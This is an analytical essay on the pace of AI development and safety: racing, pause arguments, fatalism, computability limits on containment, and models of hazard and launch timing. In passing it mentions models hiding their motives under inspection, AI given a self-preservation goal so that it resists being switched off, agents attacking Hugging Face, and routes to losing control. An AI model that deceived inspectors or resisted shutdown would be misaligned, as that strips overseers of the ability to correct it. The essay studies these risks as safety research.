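Opponents of a pause argued that safety research needs capable models to study. As evidence, they pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to work with. They worked mostly on theory, and much of it proved irrelevant to later systems. This is a good reason to distrust safety research done without capable models. But if development stopped now, researchers would still have the models of 2026, so the earlier period is little guide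 to what they could learn. The early theories might also have failed because alignment is hard, in which case experiments could fail too.

### The comparison with earlier technologies

Some supporters of continuing to build are less worried about the lag because they see it as normal. Engineers built aircraft, cars and software before they knew how to make them safe, and learned from what went wrong.

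The Comet, the first jet airliner, is probably the best historical case for continuing to build. It entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in flight within three months. The authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal failed from fatigue. Manufacturers designed later jets with this in mind, and jet travel became very safe. Engineers would probably not have learned as much if they had refused to build jets.

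Something similar can happen with AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, and developers learned a good deal from them. As long as dangerous faults first appear in mild form, developers can study the mild cases and fix the cause. Amodei comes close to this view in his November 2026 essay, where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrict their models. But he is also asking the industry to slow down, so he doesn't think the lag is harmless.

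The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice will be enough for much stronger ones. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that knows it is being inspected might hide its motives, whereas an aircraft can't deliberately hide a crack.

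The comparison fails completely for a permanent loss of control, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson to the next system.

The Comet is also weaker evidence for continuous building than it seems, because the authorities grounded the planes during the investigation. People have sometimes stopped even before an accident. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms, as one that its supporters soon lifted. Safety usually followed capability in earlier technologies, but people could usually recover from the failures, and they could stop when they needed to.

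### Less time with each model

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to the learning argument without denying that safety research depends on capable models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the best human experts in every kind of thinking, and by racing they mean developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. If racing doubles the speed of development, each model is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers get half as much safety work done at each level of capability before the next one arrives.

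Suppose that models pass through three levels before they become dangerous, and that researchers learn more from stronger models. In a month, researchers complete one unit of safety work with weak models, two with middling models and four with strong ones. The table compares four schedules.

| Schedule | Months with weak, middling and strong models | Units of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 8, 8, 8 | 56 |
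| Double speed | 4, 4, 4 | 28 |
| Fast start, slow finish | 2, 2, 20 | 86 |
| Stop at weak models for two years | 24, 0, 0 | 24 |

Stopping at weak models produces the least safety work, as expected from the learning argument. But racing produces only half as much as a steady pace, even though researchers learn four times as much from strong models as from weak ones. To match the steady pace, racing would have to double how much researchers learn each month. That could happen if faster development brought in enough extra money and computing power for safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to draw people and AI labour towards capabilities instead.

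The halt might also work better in practice than it looks in the table. After 28 months it would match double speed, without having brought the dangerous model any nearer. But it would never catch up if researchers could not learn what they needed to know from weak models.

The best schedule in the table moves quickly at first and then stays with strong models for as long as possible. Amodei makes roughly this argument for asking for a slowdown now but not in 2023. He calls the present models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

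If that is true, the learning argument no longer supports building stronger models soon, because researchers can keep using the current ones. A developer who still wanted to build the next model for safety's sake would have to show that researchers would learn something from it that they can't learn from current models, and that this knowledge would justify the risk of building it.

Safety research may sometimes require building more capable models, because nobody can check how a fault changes at the next level of capability without eventually building a model there. Bowman's plan also needed AI that was far better at research than the models of 2024. But agents in 2026 already do some useful alignment research, so that reason for pressing ahead is weaker than it was. The need to learn from more capable models still supports building them in small steps, with plenty of time between them.

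Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous. A company gains little from a warning if competition prevents it from responding. Other dangers need more than technical research. For example, countries might go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, and preventing such a war takes negotiation. AI can help people deliberate, but it can't make parliaments or rival governments agree as quickly as a developer might want.

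### Putting careful developers in front

Another argument, separate from the learning argument, is that careful developers should build at the frontier because others are building there too. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly because Amodei feared setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei said in 2024 that holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

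By 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. In the same policy, it wrote that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* says this may be partly true, but asks why it means the company should stop leading by example.

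Amodei's other reason for staying in front is to lead by example. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safer practice is commercially viable and others copy it. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. There is also some evidence that companies copy each other's safety policies. After Anthropic promised not to release models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, as TIME reported. But Anthropic has since weakened its policy, and other companies could presumably copy that too.

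A careful company that joins the race to superintelligence makes the world safer only if its chance of winning lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra competition raises it. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent if a careless company gets there first and 50 per cent if the careful one does. If the careful company has an even chance of winning, joining lowers the average risk from 60 to 55 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everybody hurry and adds five percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the average returns to 60 per cent and joining achieves nothing. With only a one-in-four chance of winning, joining would reduce the risk only if the competition added less than two and a half points.

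Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company is badly placed to judge them because one answer would require it to close. Its lead might also help its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies can't yet stop well-resourced governments from stealing their models, and that competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's outputs. A careful developer may therefore do the hardest work of reaching a new level of capability and make it cheaper for a careless one to follow.

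The belief that somebody will build these systems anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the race between two countries with invented payoffs. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then reduce the 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because it gives a country 1 instead of 0 when its rival races and 4 instead of 3 when it doesn't. Their case therefore depends on a country's own choices affecting whether its rival races. If restraint and negotiation make the rival more likely to hold back, racing can be the worse choice.

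Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection about companies. He thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop in whatever direction makes money and regulation changes what makes money. Carlsmith's list of reasons a developer might drop out also includes a moral objection, that it is unacceptable to destroy humanity yourself even if someone else will do it anyway.

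The case for being near the front is also stronger than the case for being first. Researchers need access to very capable models, but they can get that at a company in second place. In 2023 Anthropic presented itself as trying not to push the frontier forward. It generally kept its capability research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field, and said it had begun deploying Claude once the model was less far ahead of what the public already had. Karpf and some others say it has since moved into the lead. Amodei now argues that a company's example is "hugely more effective" at the frontier, though Mowshowitz notes that Amodei concedes a company can also set an example from second place.

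### Asking for a slower pace while building

At the start of 2026, Amodei was still arguing that others would go ahead regardless, according to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon agreed that a slower pace was needed. All of them continued to run companies that build frontier models.

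David Sacks, a prominent technology investor, quickly questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while winning the race and preparing to sell shares in a company that boasted of a $30 trillion market. The Future of Life Institute later made a similar charge of hypocrisy.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a detailed list of Anthropic's inconsistencies by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, set up a team to design its own chips and devoted large amounts of computing power to speeding up its own AI research. It had weakened its promise to slow down alone and said publicly that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also given Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, make it very hard for the federal government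 to block a dangerous system.

Amodei replied that the chips, computing power and AI-led research are ordinary business that predates his call for pacing, and that the weaker promises give the company necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill and the remark about second place better. He countered Calvin's list with decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as supporting California's AI safety law, delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic took these losses, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of the decisions.

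Amodei's position is consistent in principle. A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, just as a country in Carlsmith's example does best by matching its rival. But the company has to make a joint slowdown easier, or at least not harder. By that standard the draft bill matters more than the chips, because binding rules are the most likely way for all the companies to slow down together. In his November essay, Amodei opposed broad limits on state law and wanted any federal act to set a minimum that states could exceed, which answers at least part of Calvin's complaint.

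Amodei also promises that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would know. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined, since Amodei's published objections leave this unclear.

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, it would provide the evidence and raise the alarm. If the problem was close to unsolvable, it might instead support halting AI progress while researchers worked on it. Because the signs of either situation could be sudden and hard to spot, the company said it should always act as though it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In September 2026, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that it doesn't have that evidence.

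## The view that control is hopeless and concern pointless

Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and he responds by working on alignment. Some people who think the danger is at least that great conclude instead that there is no point in worrying about it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Safety research is behind capabilities.
2. It will not catch up before somebody builds AI that people can't control.
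3. Nobody can stop development.
4. So the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does.
5. Concern is worthwhile only if it can change the outcome.
6. So concern is pointless.

Someone can accept the first two steps and reject the rest. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and concluded that capability research had to slow down. A fatalist needs the third step to rule out that conclusion.

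Few people seem to defend all six steps in public, perhaps because anyone who believes them has little reason to write about it. The view is easier to find in its opponents' replies. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers people who think "the genie is out of the bottle" and that society should just let go. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* describes someone who cares about humanity's survival but sees no decent chance of helping, and who might give up alignment research and spend a large salary on short-term pleasures. That person despairs because they expect a terrible outcome, while others expect AI to replace humanity and are content with that, or even proud of it.

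### The case for giving up

The best argument for giving up works even if effort has some effect. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular winter festival, starts from a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and claims that something incredibly bad will happen if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying. If the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to outweigh five dollars, yet most people would still keep their money.

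Critics sometimes accuse AI safety advocates of arguing like Pascal's mugger, by using an enormous harm to make up for a tiny probability. Speyer considers this unfair, since no major advocate has argued that way. But he points out that if catastrophe is nearly certain, safety work has only a tiny chance of success, and the person asking you to devote your life to it is in the mugger's position. You would also be giving up what may be your little remaining time to "eat, drink and be merry".

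Speyer offers this as a possibility and doubts that the odds are so low. People know little about how AI will develop, so someone whose best model predicts near-certain doom should allow for the chance that the model is wrong. He also notes that people take precautions against very unlikely events without misjudging their probability. Wearing a seat belt on a short car journey is sensible, for example, even though he puts the chance of a serious crash at around one in a hundred million.

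### Welcoming replacement by AI

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over from present-day humanity. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

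Sutton regards this as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. He thinks people can choose whether to treat AI systems as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and warns against centralised control based on fear.

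Sutton's view differs from despair in its values. People who despair think losing human control would be a disaster, and they would be glad to learn that alignment was easier than expected. Sutton is less attached to the present arrangement, which he calls "pretty bad", and asks how much control one species on one planet should have over the future.

He isn't strictly a fatalist either. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary. But he said that most people have little influence over their own governments, let alone the long-term future, and that it is appropriate to work towards "our own local goals", such as looking after a family.

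His four reasons don't show that people should leave the matter alone. The first describes a lack of agreement today, but countries can agree to ban one activity even if they disagree about nearly everything else, including how to run the world. The fourth concerns what happens "over time", which could mean ten years or a thousand. An inevitable event can also still be bad, and efforts to delay it can still be useful, as medicine is even though everybody dies.

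Patel accepted all four reasons but disagreed about the attitude to take. He said that if people learned that a future generation would be Nazis, they would worry about handing over power, even though Nazis were human. He compared AI to children, whose parents can't plan their lives but can try to give them good values. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, although he agreed that parents could pass on general principles.

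Patel has the stronger argument, because anyone willing for AI to succeed humanity has a reason to care what that AI is like. Someone who hopes that AI will carry on science or explore the universe should be dismayed by a system that destroys humanity to maximise its score on some test. They would need alignment research to make the first outcome more likely than the second.

People's attitudes toward being replaced by AI may also affect whether it happens. Bengio worries that a small minority who would welcome AI overlords, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity, could deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself. Such a system would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Sutton does not propose anything like this.

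### What computability theory proves

A proof that control is impossible would make the second step of the fatalist's argument much stronger. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any computer can work out. A journal published a version of the paper in 2021.

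Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or carry on forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. For any program and any input, it always gives an answer, and correctly tells you whether running the program would harm people.
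2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If *T* stops, the new program goes on to cause harm. If *T* runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. The harm checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. It could do this for every *T* and *I*, which would solve the halting problem. Since nobody can do that, the perfect harm checker can't exist.

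Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would require a perfect harm checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible too.

The proof about the harm checker is valid, but it rules out only a checker that handles every possible program. Developers need to know only about the program they intend to run. A program that adds two numbers and stops is clearly harmless, even though no procedure gives the right answer for all programs. Developers could also, in principle, build only designs that they know how to analyse.

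The paper's own comparison, to busy beavers, illustrates the difference. Among simple programs of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but by 2016 mathematicians had found them for machines with up to four working states, and in 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge collaboration settled the five-state case. Particular cases quickly become hard, however. By 2016 the best known six-state machine wrote more than 10^18267 symbols, and nobody knew how many more a six-state machine could write. Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably expect a superintelligence to be harder to analyse than a six-state machine.

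The proof also doesn't apply to a checker that is allowed to make mistakes in one direction. A checker that blocks every program it can't prove harmless would block many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as its proofs were correct. Engineers do something similar for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling when they use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

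Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs. They think a superintelligence that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. That may be true, but it is a claim about usefulness that the theorem doesn't establish. In their own proof, running the program *T* is harmless whatever *T* is, because *T* has no contact with the outside world. A machine that can run any program can therefore still be safe if its designers restrict what it can do with the results, though such restrictions might also remove most of the reason for building it.

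The paper also uses Rice's theorem, a more general result about programs. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of the theorem, finding that it can't in general settle whether people can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral, so these questions may be answerable.

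Fox calls certainty a "tremendously high bar", since it would take a mathematical proof based on exact descriptions of both the system and the requirement. People don't know how to describe most of what they want from AI with that precision. But Fox thinks a proof may well be possible for some systems and requirements, such as people's ability to switch the system off.

None of this makes control easy. If Westover is right that nobody knows how to make even a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, a full proof of safety must be much further away. But as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of absolute safety. The same theorem applies to those programs, and people control most of them well enough. The theorem rules out a perfect general test for harm, but it doesn't establish how likely any particular AI system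 is to escape control.

### If control really were impossible

A valid proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would be an excellent reason never to build one, so it would not show that concern is pointless. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, concludes that they should never build superintelligence. A fatalist would also have to show that people will build it regardless.

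If control is hopeless, concern is less likely to be pointless. In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushes to superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction and otherwise gets the world it wants. If everyone accepted that control was impossible and that the chance was 100 per cent, rushing would be worth nothing to either country. Holding back would also be worth nothing if the rival rushed, but it would be worth at least 0.45 on Carlsmith's scale if the rival held back too. Neither government could then gain by racing, and each would have a strong reason to persuade the other to stop.

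A fatalist can reply that governments will not believe the proof, or that a reckless company will ignore it. Either is possible, but the outcome then depends on whether people can convince governments and restrain companies, and effort might change that.

Bengio argues that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't strictly need to solve alignment, because they could all avoid any experiment with a real risk of creating AI that nobody could control. The fatalist therefore has to be sure that both alignment and coordination will fail. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that researchers solve alignment in time and, independently, only a 10 per cent chance that governments stop development first. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent.

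Even if "nobody can stop it", people may still be able to affect it. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence even though it believes people can't prevent it. Its researchers know that the American government may ignore them, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

Bengio accepts that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles needed for human-level AI, but he thinks governments can still influence what happens next rather than leave it to market and geopolitical competition. They could, for instance, require AI companies to include independent scientists and civil society on their boards, or have non-profits compete to design better safety tests. He doesn't expect any single measure to be sufficient, but argues that "even just reducing the probability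 of catastrophes would be a win".

### From low odds to no effect

Much of the appeal of fatalism comes from treating a small chance of success, or a small improvement in that chance, as zero. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent and a large safety programme would raise it to 11. Humanity would probably fail either way, as the fatalist says, but if a bad outcome means that everyone dies, the extra percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives in a world of eight billion people.

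The value is large even when many people share the work. If 10,000 people working for ten years achieved that one point, each would on average raise the chance of a good outcome by one in a million, which is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives. One in a million is a hundred times Speyer's chance of a serious crash on a short drive. A career takes far more effort than fastening a seat belt, but it could help protect far more than one person.

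These figures depend on the work achieving something. If its effect were a hundred thousand times smaller, each person's share would be less than a tenth of a life, and Speyer's case for enjoying the time left would be much more persuasive. Work that sped up capabilities could even do harm. But these are reasons to compare projects and choose the better ones. To show that no project is worth doing, a fatalist would need evidence that every project has a negligible or harmful effect, and a low overall chance of success isn't evidence of that.

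The odds may also be better than fatalists assume. Bengio cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He treats such estimates as informed intuition, useful but not enough to base policy on. They make it hard to claim that experts agree catastrophe is coming, though they don't show that the risk is low.

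Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is far more pessimistic but still recommends effort. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". He thought humanity's chances were so poor that doubling them would still leave them at about 0 per cent, and that people would struggle to stay motivated by that goal. He suggested that they aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity than would otherwise be counterfactually obtained".

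The date made some readers wonder whether he meant it. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish, a user of the forum LessWrong, reports hearing him make nearly all the same points on other days.

Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and a project that doubles them earns one unit of dignity. Suppose the chance of survival is one in 10,000. Doubling the odds once raises it to about two in 10,000, but doubling them ten times multiplies the odds by 1,024 and raises the chance to about 9 per cent. Several projects that each look useless could therefore make a real difference together if their effects multiply in this way, though Yudkowsky warned his readers not to expect it.

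This scale is good for motivation because it shows progress where percentages don't, but it is a poor measure of value. Raising the chance of survival from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 adds a full unit of dignity and saves an expected 800,000 lives, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only about 0.15 of a unit and saves an expected 80 million. Someone deciding how much to sacrifice for safety should therefore use expected lives saved as the measure.

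### Worry and action

The fatalist's conclusion that concern is pointless is much more plausible if "concern" means a feeling than if it means acting on that feeling. Worrying doesn't by itself make any AI system safer. A person with no influence over AI may reasonably decide to think about it less, and could benefit from Sutton's advice to concentrate on family and other local goals. But some employees of AI companies affect how dangerous the next model is through their ordinary work, and some government employees write the rules. They can stop worrying too, but the danger will still depend partly on how well they do their jobs.

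The fifth step also fails, because concern can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the final outcome. A doctor who can't cure a patient can still relieve pain and may be able to prolong life. If an AI catastrophe were certain but people could delay it by ten years, billions of them would live up to ten years longer.

People who share the same pessimistic estimate can act very differently. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* claims that people who see very low odds often do nothing, when they could do whatever has the best chance of working. Yudkowsky also worried about people who avoid the bad news by adopting whatever comforting assumption makes their own plan look promising. He wanted them to keep acting on what they believed was true, even if it was sad.

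Landfish thinks the strategy is right but finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing because it usually refers to terminally ill people who accept death. He prefers an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly can "play to their outs" by working out which unlikely cards would still win the game and playing as if one of them will come. This lets the player stay hopeful and careful without pretending to be ahead.

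Several commenters on his post thought this was dangerous because nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, whereas a card player knows what is in the deck. Someone who believes they have found the only way might do something reckless to bring it about, and it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Landfish agrees that most violent or crazy plans are stupid and unlikely to work. Despair can therefore cause harm by leading people to act desperately, as well as by leading them to do nothing.

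There is little evidence about which reaction is more common. Landfish mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail, but he says he doesn't know how large the effect is. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had presumably heard many warnings and did not give up, but a list of signatures leaves out anyone who heard the same warnings and did.

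Surveys that only ask people how dangerous they think AI is can't show whether warnings paralyse the public or rouse it either, because a frightened person might write to a politician or stop reading the news. A better test would give some randomly chosen groups only a warning and others a warning with something practical to do, and record what people did over the following months. Until researchers have run such tests on a large scale, claims about either effect are mostly guesses.

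## Does extra time make AI safer?

People who want to slow AI development for safety assume that researchers will use the extra time well. Fatalists deny that extra time would help. Some supporters of building frontier models think researchers gain little from waiting unless they have stronger models to study. People who want more funding for safety research, or want AI to do the research, hope to make more progress each month.

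Much of this disagreement is about safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. A delay of a few months could remove most of the danger if safety productivity is high, but ten years might not be enough if it is very low. Nobody has measured it, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out how much time would be needed at different levels of productivity.

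### How delay affects danger

Gan describes danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. Hazard adds up over time, so 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of losing control within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent.

The hazard has two parts, as in Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power. Running a model adds state hazard for as long as it is in use, and moving to a stronger model adds step hazard, regardless of how long the move takes.

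The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both, for later models as well as the current one:

Hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

If a company takes twice as long to make the same advance and *S* stays the same, the total state hazard doubles and the total step hazard is unchanged. Delay therefore raises the overall hazard unless researchers learn enough in the meantime to offset the increase.

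Gan calculates what several pacing rules would do if safety research achieved nothing. Fixed shares of computing power that stretched development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that let companies use only older models in their research would raise it by 16.8 points. A one-year pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because the company's stock of chips would keep growing during the pause and the company would then move through the dangerous levels faster. That result assumes that each step is no more dangerous when taken quickly, which people who worry about an overhang doubt.

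### How much time a safety limit requires

In Gan's main example, a ceiling limits the hazard to about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 per cent in total, and a deadline limits development to 30 months. Those 30 months are the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that a rival would need to catch up.

The AI Futures Project judges the risk of catastrophe to be 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent with regulation. Gan uses the second figure to set safety productivity. He assumes that the regulation would work like a one-year pause at the start, and calculates that to bring the risk down to 40 per cent, researchers would have to learn enough each month of that year to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The paper can't be evidence that extra time makes AI safer, because it assumes that it does. It is useful for working out what follows if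 that assumption is right or too optimistic.

At this "fitted" productivity, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
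4. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months, using unrounded figures.

That fits within 30 months, but it is a minimum, because a company that spent everything on safety research would never build the final model.

The minimum is inversely proportional to safety productivity. Only the 17.2 months in the table is Gan's own figure. The other times are that figure divided by safety productivity.

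| Safety productivity compared with the fitted value | Minimum time | Conclusion it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 8.6 months | Spend more on safety research, with little or no delay |
| The same | 17.2 months | Slow down for up to a year and do much more safety research |
| Half | About 34 months | Slow down for longer, together with rivals, or find a way to make safety research more productive |
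| A tenth | About 172 months | Halt development internationally for many years |
| Zero | No delay is enough | Never build the final model, or give up if that seems impossible |

Gan's equations imply that if productivity were double the fitted value, a company could meet the ceiling with no delay. It would have to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5 to about 21 per cent, taking the difference from the computing power that serves its customers.

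At half the fitted productivity, the minimum is four months longer than the deadline allows, so no plan can both meet the deadline and stay under the ceiling. The minimum just fits the deadline at 0.57 of the fitted productivity. Real plans need more time than the minimum. In Gan's simulation, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling needs 25 months of delay at half the fitted productivity and 52 at a quarter. Someone who expects productivity to be this low has a strong reason to seek an agreement with rivals, since that would move the deadline.

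If safety research were a tenth as productive as the fitted value, the minimum would be more than 14 years, which is closer to the decades that Barnett and Scher have in mind. Automated alignment research could also matter most in this case. If AI systems made safety research ten times as productive, the minimum would return to 17.2 months.

At zero, people can stay under the ceiling only by never building the final model. Anyone who also believes that somebody will build it anyway is close to fatalism.

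### Safety against lost services

In the plan that Gan examines most closely, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, without advancing capabilities. It then develops its models at the original full speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts capability research a year late needs to give it only 12.5 per cent of that power, instead of 50 per cent. The rest can go to safety research or to customers.

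The table compares three versions. Productivity is again relative to the fitted value, and losses are shares of the value customers would have received at full speed.

| Plan | Productivity it needs to meet the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
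| One year of safety research, then 5 per cent to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40 per cent to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

Proceeding at full speed loses no services but carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Anyone who believes that figure should consider the losses under all three plans small by comparison.

The first plan leaves customers with no service for 30 months. Its five-year loss is only 13 per cent because normal service then resumes on a much larger stock of chips. A company without revenue for two and a half years would presumably need public money. But the plan still works if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as expected, with an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case. The third plan is much cheaper but has no margin for error. Better evidence about research productivity would either let a regulator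 choose the cheaper plan with confidence or show that it was too risky.

All three plans begin with months of safety research on the weakest model, so they depend on its results still applying to stronger ones. If they do, Gan finds that the best time for a one-year pause is at the start. Moving the computing power for capability research into safety during that year would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If instead half of all early knowledge becomes useless by the end, and safety research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time to start the pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. But the benefit of waiting is small, with a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

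### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Gan doesn't account for the people who die of other causes during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching now then gives people longer lives on average than never launching if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

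People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching early. To see why, suppose a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year of waiting.

- If safety research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 50.5 per cent. That is a relative gain of 1 per cent, which is less than the 2.5 per cent lost to other deaths, so it is best to launch at once.
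- If it removes 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.
- If it removes 90 per cent a year, the best wait is only about 20 months, and the risk is then about 1 per cent.

There is an exception. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, Bostrom's model recommends never launching.

He expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have built AGI, because researchers can then study the AGI itself instead of weaker systems. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. The pause should be shorter if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it keeps failing them. Gan's results favour an early pause mainly because he assumes that knowledge gained early keeps its value,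 so the two disagree about when researchers learn the most useful things.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A temporary pause could also become permanent, so nobody would ever get the benefits of advanced AI.

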